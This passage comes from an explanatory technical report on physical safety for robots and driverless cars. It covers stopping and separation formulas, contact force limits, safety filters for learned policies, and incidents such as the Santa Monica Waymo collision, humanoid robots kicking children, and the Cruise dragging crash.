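
Engineers can also start from the distance D at which someone might come into view and work out the highest speed that still lets the robot stop:

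v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car can stop in time from at most 11.7 mph if a child appears 3 metres ahead, and from at most 5.8 mph if the child appears 1 metre ahead. To rule out hitting a child who appears 1 metre ahead, the car would have to pass every parked van at 5.8 mph or less. Developers therefore have to decide which surprises a robot must be able to stop for. Streeter reports that Serve's robots slow down near blind corners and in crowds, but he doesn't give the speeds.

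### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, used video to reconstruct the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

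The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into the next street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The regulator's opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), described the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB's later account places it in the queue. The girl came from the car's left and the collision was near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path.

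Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. That left (6/17)², or about one eighth, of its kinetic energy. The NTSB also gives 17 mph but has not published an impact speed. The federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report too.

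These two speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of a slower approach. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking from 15.9 mph to a standstill, because 17² − 6² is about 15.9². With the same brakes and reaction time, a car doing 15 mph when the girl came into view would have stopped just short of her. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, it would have had about 60 cm to spare, and a car doing 10 mph would have had 2.8 metres. The 17 and 6 mph figures are approximate, so the 60 cm is much less certain than the 2.8 metres.

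Using a peer-reviewed model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A human who braked as hard as the car would hit her at that speed if they started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car did, which is plausible. But Waymo appears to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed as the car. A driver who had noticed the children and the crossing guard might have slowed down before the girl appeared.

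Investigators are still examining whether 17 mph was too fast. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a school zone with a limit of 15 mph had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Neither agency has published the car's speed inside that zone. The car could have obeyed the lower limit and then accelerated gently to 17 mph.

NHTSA is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" around a school at drop-off time and how Waymo intends its cars to behave there. It asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and determine the speed limit in them. The space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* that police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. The NTSB's preliminary account gives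 no probable cause. The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November but reported no outcome. Nothing published so far attributes the collision to a learned component.

A posted speed limit protects children only if the car obeys it. In October, NHTSA began considering a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

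### Keeping a distance from the car ahead

A car that follows another needs less room than one that meets a stationary obstacle, because the car ahead also takes some distance to stop. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, turned this into a rule. It belongs to a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines when an automated car is driving safely enough not to be to blame for a crash. The minimum following distance is

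d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

The first term is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed vᵣ during its response time ρ (rho). The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates as hard as it can, at rate a, throughout that time. Its speed has then risen to vᵣ + aρ, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed if it brakes at rate b, the least braking the developer guarantees. The final term subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop from speed v_f if it brakes at rate B, the hardest braking the rule covers.

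Suppose both cars travel at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². In metres, the distance is

6.71 + 0.25 + 25.96 − 11.24 = 21.68

This result holds only if the front car never slows faster than B. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the final term disappears and the rear car needs 32.9 metres. RSS also assumes a limit on pedestrians' speed. Where the view is blocked, the car must allow for someone coming out at up to a reasonable speed. If it injures a child who runs out faster than that, the car is not responsible under RSS.

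One objection to RSS is that a developer can get almost any following distance by choosing the numbers. If b, the braking assumed for the automated car, rises from 4 to 7 m/s², the required gap falls from 21.7 to 10.5 metres, although the car may manage 7 m/s² only on a dry road. With the more cautious value, other drivers can cut into the 21.7-metre gap, and the automated car has to drop back each time.

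Koopman, Osyk and Weast pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that braking depends on slopes, bends and grip, which can change during an emergency stop. They also showed that two cars can collide while braking even if the formula puts their stopping points safely apart. For example, a rear car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres, while a front car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops in 28 metres. Without a response time, the formula therefore requires no gap between them. But the rear car gains 3.1 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car if the initial gap were smaller than that.

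The formula also takes the measured distances and speeds as correct. It can't protect a cyclist whom the sensors have missed.

### Keeping a distance from a person

Standards for industrial robots include a similar calculation for people. In Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, the founder of the safety-software company 3Laws lists ISO 10218 as the main standard for these robots and ISO/TS 15066 as supplementary guidance for those that work alongside people. The robot must stop before contact if the distance between them falls to

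S = v_h(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + D + C + Z_h + Zᵣ

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person, Tᵣ is the robot's reaction time, Tₛ is the time it takes to stop and D is its braking distance. C allows for a part of the body that the sensor may not have detected yet, such as an outstretched arm. Z_h and Zᵣ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

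For someone who walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to stop, the distance before sensor margins is

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.31 metres

The person covers 0.96 metres of this distance because they keep walking while the robot reacts and brakes. Slowing the robot still helps a lot because it stops sooner. At half the speed and with the same braking, it stops in 0.25 seconds and the distance falls to 0.67 metres. With the robot at its original speed and a child running towards it at 3 m/s, the distance rises to 2.15 metres.

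Sharif wants such zones to grow and shrink continuously as people and robots move, replacing the fence with what he calls a "virtual cell". His company has a commercial interest in this, but the calculation supports the idea, because a zone sized for the robot's top speed would be larger than necessary most of the time.

Even a flexible zone can bring back the freezing robot problem on a pavement, because the formula assumes that anyone nearby may turn and walk straight at the robot. To keep the robot moving among people, its developer has to accept that it may touch someone, and limit how much that contact can hurt.

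### How hard a robot may touch someone

ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for force and pressure because they cause different injuries. A force of 110 N, roughly the weight of 11 kg, is tolerable from a broad padded surface. The same force applied through an edge with an area of 0.5 cm² produces a pressure of 220 N/cm², above the abdomen's limit of 140 N/cm².

The limits also depend on the part of the body and on whether the robot traps it or only bumps into it. A person who is free to move can recoil from a bump, so most limits for a brief impact are twice those for trapping.

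| Part of the body | Steady force | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | not allowed |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |

Engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F takes F²/(2k) of energy. The guidance gives the abdomen a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, so the limit of 220 newtons corresponds to 2.4 joules. A robot limb that hits with an effective mass of 2 kg has this much energy at about 1.6 m/s. At 5 m/s it has 25 joules, ten times the limit. NEO has about 29 joules at walking speed, although its soft body would absorb some of that and the person would move back.

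The pressure limits come from tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt. That is a sensible basis for protecting factory staff, who are trained adults. The guidance has no values for children, whose bodies are smaller and less developed.

A child's height may matter even more than the child's fragility. A five-year-old is about 1.1 metres tall, so the child's face is roughly level with an adult's abdomen. A robot arm moving at that height within the limit for the abdomen could hit a child's face with 220 newtons, although the guidance allows no impact to the face. A developer who expects children near the robot therefore has to apply the limits for the face at the height of an adult's abdomen.

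### Humanoids that kick

On 1 June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Urumqi, China. The robot staggered backwards, regained its balance and carried on with its routine, according to Newsbomb's *Κίνα*. The boy fell in pain but was not seriously hurt, and his mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that his parents went to the police.

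Nobody has published the speed or force of the kick. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, relays that the robot weighs about 70 lb (32 kg) and that its joints produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque. If a leg is 60 cm long, a torque of 100 newton-metres at the hip pushes the foot forward with about 167 newtons. This exceeds the 110 newtons allowed for steady pressure on an adult's abdomen. The momentum of a swinging leg adds to the force.

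It is unclear who or what was controlling the robot. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* calls the routine "pre-scripted" and blames poor crowd control, but doesn't give a source for the claim that it was scripted. The AI Incident Database lists teleoperation (remote control by a person) among the systems allegedly involved. Both could be right, since an operator can start a prepared routine remotely. According to the subheading of Prada's article, engineers said the robot was working "as intended", but the article doesn't identify any engineers or explain what they meant.

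A scripted routine can still involve learning. The script can specify the kick while a learned policy keeps the robot balanced, much like the policies in earlier sections that follow walking commands. No report shows that such a policy caused the kick. If the script called for a kick and the boy was standing in the foot's path, all the software could have worked correctly. Whether the script or a learned policy caused the kick, a limit on speed or distance would have helped, but only if the robot or a member of staff had noticed the boy.

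Human control does not necessarily prevent accidents. *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an automatically generated OECD summary, reports that a G1 kicked an engineer in December 2025 while copying a person's movements, and classes the kick as a malfunction. But a robot can also hit someone without malfunctioning if it copies a kick from a person who has more room than it does.

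In a later and much more harmful case, a Unitree humanoid in a martial arts demonstration at a museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), also an automatically generated summary, reports that her family settled with the museum's operator. Both cases fit the concern about height, but neither report gives enough detail to compare the force of the kicks.

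Allegations about stronger machines are harder to assess. The Western Journal's *Chinese Clown Robot Nails Innocent Child* repeats an engineer's claim, made in a lawsuit against the American company Figure AI, that the company's humanoids could fracture a human skull. The engineer says the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

### Why stopping may not be enough

A wheeled robot that cuts power to its motors and applies its brakes usually stays where it is. A two-legged humanoid may collapse if its motors lose power, and it can land on anyone within a distance of about its own height. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing and may need to take a step first. The braking distance D in the separation formula therefore has to include any such steps, and the developer also has to allow for the area where the robot could fall.

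A robot can keep moving after it falls. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026, a robot tripped, fell and kept throwing kung-fu kicks while the performers around it backed away, according to NDTV. NDTV says the number of people had confused the robot, but gives no evidence for this. The Western Journal mentions a G1 that fell during a martial arts performance and gave a man a bloody nose.

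A robot that detected the fall could end the routine and hold its limbs still or move them slowly. It would need to measure only its body's angle and movement, so this would work even if the cameras had missed everyone nearby. The robot would still have to tell an accidental fall from a deliberate roll, but a developer could avoid this problem by leaving rolls out of shows near an audience.

TVB News reports that some commentators called for buffer zones around performing robots after the Urumqi kick. The size of the zone depends on how quickly someone can stop the show. If a distracted staff member takes two seconds to react, a child walking at 1.6 m/s gets 3.2 metres closer. The zone also has to cover the time the robot needs to stop, the reach of its leg and any distance it drifts during the routine, so a line on the floor would have to be well over 4 metres away. A barrier that children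 cannot cross can be much closer, because it doesn't depend on anybody's reaction. Sharif notes that ISO is still drafting a standard for legged industrial robots, which is for workplaces rather than shows.

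## Software that overrides unsafe actions

A learned policy can propose a movement that breaks a limit on speed or distance, so developers often put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter tests whether the robot could still avoid harm after taking each proposed action. It sends actions that pass to the motors unchanged and replaces the others, usually with the closest action that passes. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter for race cars that accepts proposed actions from any control algorithm. Such a filter can therefore work with a neural network that nobody can interpret, or even with a human driver, as in *Safety with Agency* (2025).

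A filter has to check what an action could lead to because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, an action can break no rule now and still make a later failure unavoidable. For example, if a delivery robot needs a metre to stop and is heading towards a pedestrian 80 cm away, it hasn't touched anyone yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Most filters check that a safe way to continue exists by using control barrier functions, using reachability analysis or always keeping a verified stopping plan.

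### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a number, h, that stays at or above zero as long as the robot is in a state its developer considers safe. For a robot driving straight towards someone who is standing still, it could be

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the person, v is the robot's speed and b is its maximum deceleration. The last term is the braking distance, and 0.5 metres is the gap the developer wants to leave. If d is 2 metres, v is 1.5 m/s and b is 2 m/s², h is about 0.94 metres, which is the distance the robot would have to spare beyond the required gap if it braked now.

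The filter limits how fast this reserve may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The developer chooses α (alpha). If α is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 0.94 metres per second at first. This limit shrinks as h does, so h never falls below zero. At least 37% of the initial reserve remains after one second and 14% after two.

When the robot accelerates at a rate a, h changes at a rate of −v − va/b, because the gap closes and the braking distance grows. With the numbers above, the condition becomes

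−1.5 − 0.75a ≥ −0.94, so a ≤ −0.75

The robot must therefore brake at 0.75 m/s² or harder. If the policy's output is to accelerate, the filter replaces it with braking at 0.75 m/s². If the output is to brake at 1 m/s², the filter does not change it. Raising α to 2 per second would allow the robot to accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² and postpone more of the braking.

A robot with many motors needs a more general version, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes. If u is the list of motor commands, the filter solves this problem for every proposal:

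minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The problem may have no solution. If the person in the example walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gap closes at 2.5 m/s and the condition requires braking at 2.08 m/s², which is more than the robot can manage. The guarantee then fails, but a collision isn't inevitable, because braking at 2 m/s² would stop the robot in 0.75 seconds with 69 cm between them.

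The fault is that the formula for h assumes people stand still. A developer can correct it by also subtracting the distance the person covers while the robot brakes. At 1 m/s this is 0.75 metres, which reduces h to 0.19 metres and requires braking at 1.85 m/s², which the robot can do. For someone approaching at 1.5 m/s, h would already be negative, and the robot could no longer preserve the half-metre gap by braking. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed maximum walking speed. *Physical AI* adds that a filter needs up-to-date measurements with justified error margins, and a fallback for when the calculation finds no solution.

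### Reachability analysis

An engineer can easily write down h for a robot moving in a straight line, but it is harder for one that can also steer, tip over or swing an arm. Reachability analysis instead computes the boundary between safe and unsafe states. It starts from failure states, such as touching a person, and works backwards. If every available action in a state leads to failure, that state is unsafe too. Repeating this step until no more unsafe states are found leaves the largest set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

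In mathematical terms, the computation finds a value V for each state x:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V(x′) }

The safety margin g(x) might be the current distance to the nearest person. The robot's action u and the person's movement w lead to the next state, x′. V is the smallest margin the robot would ever have if it always acted as well as possible while people moved in the worst way the model allows. The safe states are those where V isn't negative.

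A filter based on V can leave the policy's actions unchanged until the robot reaches the boundary. In the example with the standing person, a robot that kept driving at 1.5 m/s would travel another 94 cm before the filter applied the brakes fully. The barrier filter with an α of 1 would start braking immediately and more gently.

The number of states limits exact computation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, puts the limit at about six continuous quantities. If the computer considers 100 values of each quantity, distance and speed alone give 10,000 combinations, and six quantities give a trillion. A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 58 quantities, because each joint has a position and a speed.

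Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. *FAITH* (2026) did this for a 29-joint humanoid that had to keep clear of a person, represented by boxes. In a walking task, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and earned 97% as much reward as it did without a filter. When no action meets the learned safety condition, the filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, for example, the robot stopped trying to balance and fell away from the person. The policies also ran on a physical Unitree G1.

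A success rate of 99.95% still means one failure in 2,000. If the filter and the policy were trained in the same simulator, they may also have the same errors.

### Always keeping a verified stop ready

If a filter can find one safe plan from the robot's current state, it does not have to identify every safe state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods that rely on such a backup plan. One example is a filter, or "shield", for robot arms, developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Thumm and Althoff tested it in simulation in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022).

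Every 4 milliseconds, the software plans a short piece of the movement that the policy outputs, followed by a complete stop. It then calculates all the space that the arm and the person could each occupy until the arm is at rest. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm carries out the short piece and the software repeats the check. Otherwise, the arm follows the stopping plan that passed the previous check. Because the arm starts at rest and every plan ends at rest, the arm always has a verified plan to follow.

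The calculation assumes that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s, a value from the safety standard ISO 13855. A joint turning at its top speed in these tests needs about 0.23 seconds to stop, and a hand could travel 45 cm in that time. The policy chooses a new target about every 200 milliseconds, so the software can check about 50 times between choices and react if the person suddenly reaches out.

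Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and one without. Both had to move the arm to random positions beside a simulated person, who repeated recorded human movements. The unshielded policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of attempts, and the shielded one caused none. By the end of training, both reached the target in about 65% of attempts. Most of the shielded policy's other attempts ran out of time, often because the person was blocking the target.

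About 10% of the shielded attempts ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. The filter doesn't prevent this, since it guarantees only that the arm will have stopped before contact. The guarantee assumes that the arm follows its plan exactly, that the sensors locate the person within a known margin of error, and that the person stays below a maximum speed, which a child running at 3 m/s would exceed.

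### Leaving the filter on during training

A filter can also protect people while a policy is learning. In a second experiment by Thumm and Althoff, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. Without the shield, the policy collided with the person in nearly every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of attempts later on. Each collision ended the attempt, so the policy got little practice at the rest of the route and never learned to reach the target. With the shield, the policy learned to move around the person.

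*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that converts whatever the policy outputs into a movement that respects the constraints, both in training and in use. After training in simulation, a real robot delivered a cup of water to a person looking at a phone. It kept the cup upright and avoided the person's arm when they reached for an orange. A neural network that models the shape of the human body provided the distance to the person, so the protection also depended on that network's accuracy.

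Developers have long suspected that a filter limits how well a policy can learn to do its job. Oh and colleagues proved in 2026, in a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), that it need not. Their theorem concerns a "perfect" filter, one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. If training brings a policy within ε of the best possible reward with this filter switched on, then the policy and filter together satisfy

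V(policy with filter) ≥ V(best safe policy) − ε

Here, V is the expected long-run reward. The result follows because the filter blocks only unsafe actions and the learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings.

The theorem requires that training starts in a safe state, that the environment's rules stay the same, and that a perfect filter exists. The last condition is demanding. "Safe" in this paper means that the probability of failure is zero, whereas constrained reinforcement learning limits average harm. If anyone on a pavement might lunge at the robot at any speed, hardly any state near people is safe in this sense, and even the best safe policy would deliver very little.

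The experiments tested the theorem with a simulated wheeled robot among fixed walls and pillars. One version of the filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action if the robot could still reach a known safe state such as a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another version relied on a neural network's estimate of V and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred under either of two training methods without a filter. With either filter, the policy earned at least as much reward as with those methods. Stopping was always safe in these tests because nothing else moved. Among people, a filter would also have to predict who might walk into the robot's path.

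Training with a filter can make a policy dependent on it. In Oh and colleagues' setup, the reward depends on the action the robot actually takes, so a policy that always proposes full speed and relies on the filter to brake can earn as much as one that slows down by itself. Removing the filter or loosening its limits later may leave a policy that has never learned to brake. The theorem therefore covers only a robot that uses the same filter in training and in service.

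### What interventions cost

Adding a filter to a finished policy is riskier for the robot's performance, because the filter can cause distribution shift by moving the robot into positions that the policy never encountered in training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations. It compared a barrier filter, which pushed the arm away from moving objects, with a filter called PACS, which slowed or stopped the arm along its intended path.

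In three simulated tasks, the average success rate was 4% with the barrier filter and about 70% with PACS. A standard controller without a filter succeeded 91% of the time. Switching off PACS's safety stops made almost no difference to its success rate, so the stops explain little of the gap between PACS and the standard controller. The researchers attribute much of that gap to small errors in translating the policy's commands into this robot's joint movements.

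The team then tested a real arm beside people. It sorted blocks while a person took some of them, picked blocks out of a moving hand, and brought food on a fork to a printed face with a hole for a mouth. Because the fork could hit an eye, the researchers limited its impact energy to a thousandth of a joule. Policies succeeded in 80% of trials with PACS and 79% without it. The researchers recorded no violations of the safety limits with PACS. Without it, the arm broke the limits 56% of the time, and every trial included at least one violation. In the sorting task, policies succeeded in 43% of trials with the barrier filter and 80% with PACS.

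One drawback of braking along the planned path is that if somebody stops in the way, the arm waits until they move. Römer and colleagues leave planning a new route around stationary obstacles to future work. On a pavement, a robot with only this filter would often be stuck.

Frequent interventions can also make a robot's movements jerky. A developer might try to reduce them by subtracting from the robot's reward whenever the filter intervenes, but Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this penalty hard to tune. In one simulated task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 led the policy to avoid interventions but perform worse at its task.

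Checking the policy's whole next action before the robot started it was more successful. If the action was likely to trigger an emergency stop, the software replaced it with a nearby safe action or tried random alternatives until one passed. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a person, interventions fell from 2.5% of decisions to about 0.25%. Choosing random alternatives did not reduce performance, and choosing a nearby action reduced it only slightly. The original filter stayed on as a backup.

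The nearest safe action is not always the most useful one. If a robot is heading towards a lamp post, the smallest change may be to slow down, although steering around the post would save time. *FAITH* therefore trains its filter to take later rewards into account. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) instead retrains a humanoid's existing policy with information about the constraints that its filter enforces. Oh and colleagues' theorem implies that a policy doesn't need this information if it trains for long enough with a perfect filter. Retraining with this information may still help if the policy is already trained or the filter is imperfect.

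### Stress tests on a simulated humanoid

A filter for a humanoid has to keep every part of the body clear of every obstacle. If the software divides the body into 20 parts and there are 30 obstacles, it has 600 distances to check. Moving one arm away from an obstacle may also bring the other arm closer to something else. *SPARK* (2025), a toolkit for testing safe humanoid control, names complex dynamics and the need to protect individual limbs as the main challenges.

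Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, examined how filters from the toolkit cope with difficult conditions. A simulated Unitree G1 had to move its arms to target positions among stationary obstacles. The main comparison covered six filters, with three runs of 5,000 steps each:

- CBF uses control barrier functions.
- PFM, the potential field method, pushes the robot away from obstacles as if they repelled it.
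- SMA, the sliding mode algorithm, reacts when the robot approaches the boundary of the safe set.
- SSA, the safe set algorithm, uses a safety index to choose actions that keep the robot within the safe set.
- RSSA is a variant of SSA.
- RSSS is a variant of SSS, the sublevel safe set algorithm, which combines ideas from SSA and CBF.

PFM came closest to the target positions but had the most collisions, while SMA had the fewest. The team then varied the number of obstacles for five filters, using SSS instead of the two variants. The table shows the number of simulation steps in which the robot was colliding.

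| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Four of the five filters prevented all collisions in the scene with 5 obstacles, but none of the five did in the scene with 15. Testing only the easier scene would have made those four look equally safe. Collisions are counted in steps, so one long contact can count as much as many brief ones. Three filters did better with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that the positions of the obstacles matter as well as their number.

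Ghosh and colleagues also gave the filters inaccurate or outdated distances, and the best filter depended on the type of error. Random errors led to many more collisions when the robot used PFM, while collisions under CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable. When the distances were out of date, PFM had the fewest collisions, and SSA had the most at the longest delay. Delays would probably matter more among people, who move, than in these tests, where the obstacles stayed still.

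Some runs produced repeated "No Solution" messages, which may mean that no action satisfied all the constraints, as in the example where the robot had to brake harder than it could. The team did not count how often this happened. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. It covers only one SPARK task, and each run took several hours, which limited the number of repetitions. The results are good evidence that an easy test can hide differences between filters, but they are too few to rank the filters for use in a real humanoid.

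### Hazards that distance does not capture

The filters described so far mostly enforce limits on distance, speed or force, so they can miss dangers like the one in Pappas's example of a robot arm pouring hot water. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table.

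A hot drink is a more common example. The barrier function above keeps half a metre between the robot and a person, but a developer might want a full metre when the robot is carrying hot coffee. At the same distance and speed, h would fall from 0.94 to 0.44 metres, and the required braking would rise from 0.75 to 1.42 m/s². The filter can enforce either margin, but another part of the system has to recognise the coffee and choose the right margin. The system may also have to limit how hard the robot brakes, since an abrupt stop can spill the drink.

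Some systems already choose constraints in this way. Tsai and colleagues describe physical experiments in which a filter restricted a robot arm differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water. The filter also stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. Another system, CORE, which Robey and Pappas helped to develop, infers rules from camera images and marks areas that a robot should avoid. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or drawing the boundary in the wrong place. The robot did not cross a correctly drawn boundary. For hazards like these, a mathematical guarantee about the filter covers only part of the risk.

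Cameras may not be enough to choose the constraint. A hot glass can look exactly like a cold one, so a robot may need a temperature sensor before it hands the glass to someone. It may also need a record of earlier events. If another request interrupts a robot while it is rinsing a cloth it used to wipe up paint, the folded cloth may hide the paint. Tsai and colleagues propose that a restriction should stay in force until the robot has evidence that the danger is gone. When the robot cannot see whether the lamp cord is caught, it should look from another angle or ask.

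This caution could make a household robot tiresome, because many homes contain tangled cords and cups with unknown contents. Tsai and colleagues therefore want tests to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harm. Their paper is a research agenda with no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often a robot would have to ask for help.

More capable models may recognise more of these hazards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows a Gemini Robotics model analysing a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identifies electric shock as the risk and estimates the last moment when someone could intervene. The company says its models can also detect people entering a robot's working area and are designed to stop work when this happens.

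But Google DeepMind describes this stop as part of its ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In a safety-rated stop, the sensors, electronics and software meet a standard for how rarely they may fail. Developers who use these models near people therefore need a separate, safety-rated way to detect people and stop the robot. Google DeepMind also warns that it has not tested its models on every type of robot and makes users responsible for operating them safely.

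## Stopping safely and calling on a human

A safety filter depends on working sensors, computers and brakes. When one of these fails, or the robot can't handle a situation, the robot has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a safe place. For example, a driverless lorry made by the American company Aurora should pull off the motorway if it requests remote help and nobody answers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

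### From a fault to a standstill

The robot first has to detect the fault. This is easiest when a component stops working completely. Suppose a car's main computer sends a signal every tenth of a second, and a backup takes over when three signals in a row are missing. At 30 mph, the car travels 4 metres in that time. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings is harder to catch. Software can compare the speed of the wheels with the speed at which lidar shows the surroundings passing, but a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong.

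The software then chooses a fallback that the robot can still carry out. A car that has lost one side radar might drive slowly to the next parking space, while a car that can't steer has to brake in its lane.

Finally, the robot has to carry out the fallback with the parts that still work, so developers duplicate important parts, such as the computer and the power supply to the brakes. If the front camera has failed, the car may have to steer to the kerb using its last good image. At 17 mph the car moves 7.6 metres every second, so the image soon becomes useless.

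### When stopping is dangerous

A railway crossing is one of the worst places to stop. Automatic crossing signals in the United States must give at least 20 seconds' warning of a train. If a car breaks down on the track but can still creep forward at 2 mph, it needs about 11 seconds to move 10 metres. That leaves nine seconds to detect the fault and decide to keep moving. Developers can mark crossings as no-stopping zones on the car's map and have it wait before the track until there is room on the other side.

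Cutting the power to a humanoid is dangerous because it can make the robot fall. If a robot of NEO's height is leaning by 5 degrees when its motors lose power, and it falls like a rigid pole, it hits the ground about 1.2 seconds later. A bystander has about that long to get away if the emergency button cuts the power immediately. A safer button would make the robot crouch or sit down before its motors switch off, but this works only if the leg joints and the battery are still working.

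### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A robot can also cause more harm by moving again after it has stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped.

According to the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, the car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic, so it set off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

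The vehicle misclassified what had happened and pulled over, which caused further injury. Pulling over would have been a reasonable response to a knock on the side.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Regulators said the company had not initially shown them the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to such crashes. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of reports to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

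A car shouldn't always stay put after a collision either, as the railway crossing shows. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars should pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a human has confirmed it. To do that safely, a car first has to make sure that nobody is underneath it.

### Planning for a failure before it happens

The harm a failure causes depends partly on what the robot was doing just before. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past someone in a hallway. If the robot holds the bottle on the side away from the person, a failed grip is less likely to scald them.

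Their method chooses the robot's successive positions, x₁ to x_T, to minimise

Σₜ [ V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w · Σ P·S ]

V is the penalty for moving from one position to the next. P is the probability that part of the robot, or something it carries, would harm a particular person or object if a failure happened at that moment. S is the severity of that harm, and the inner sum covers everything nearby. The weight w determines how much extra movement the robot makes to reduce the harm.

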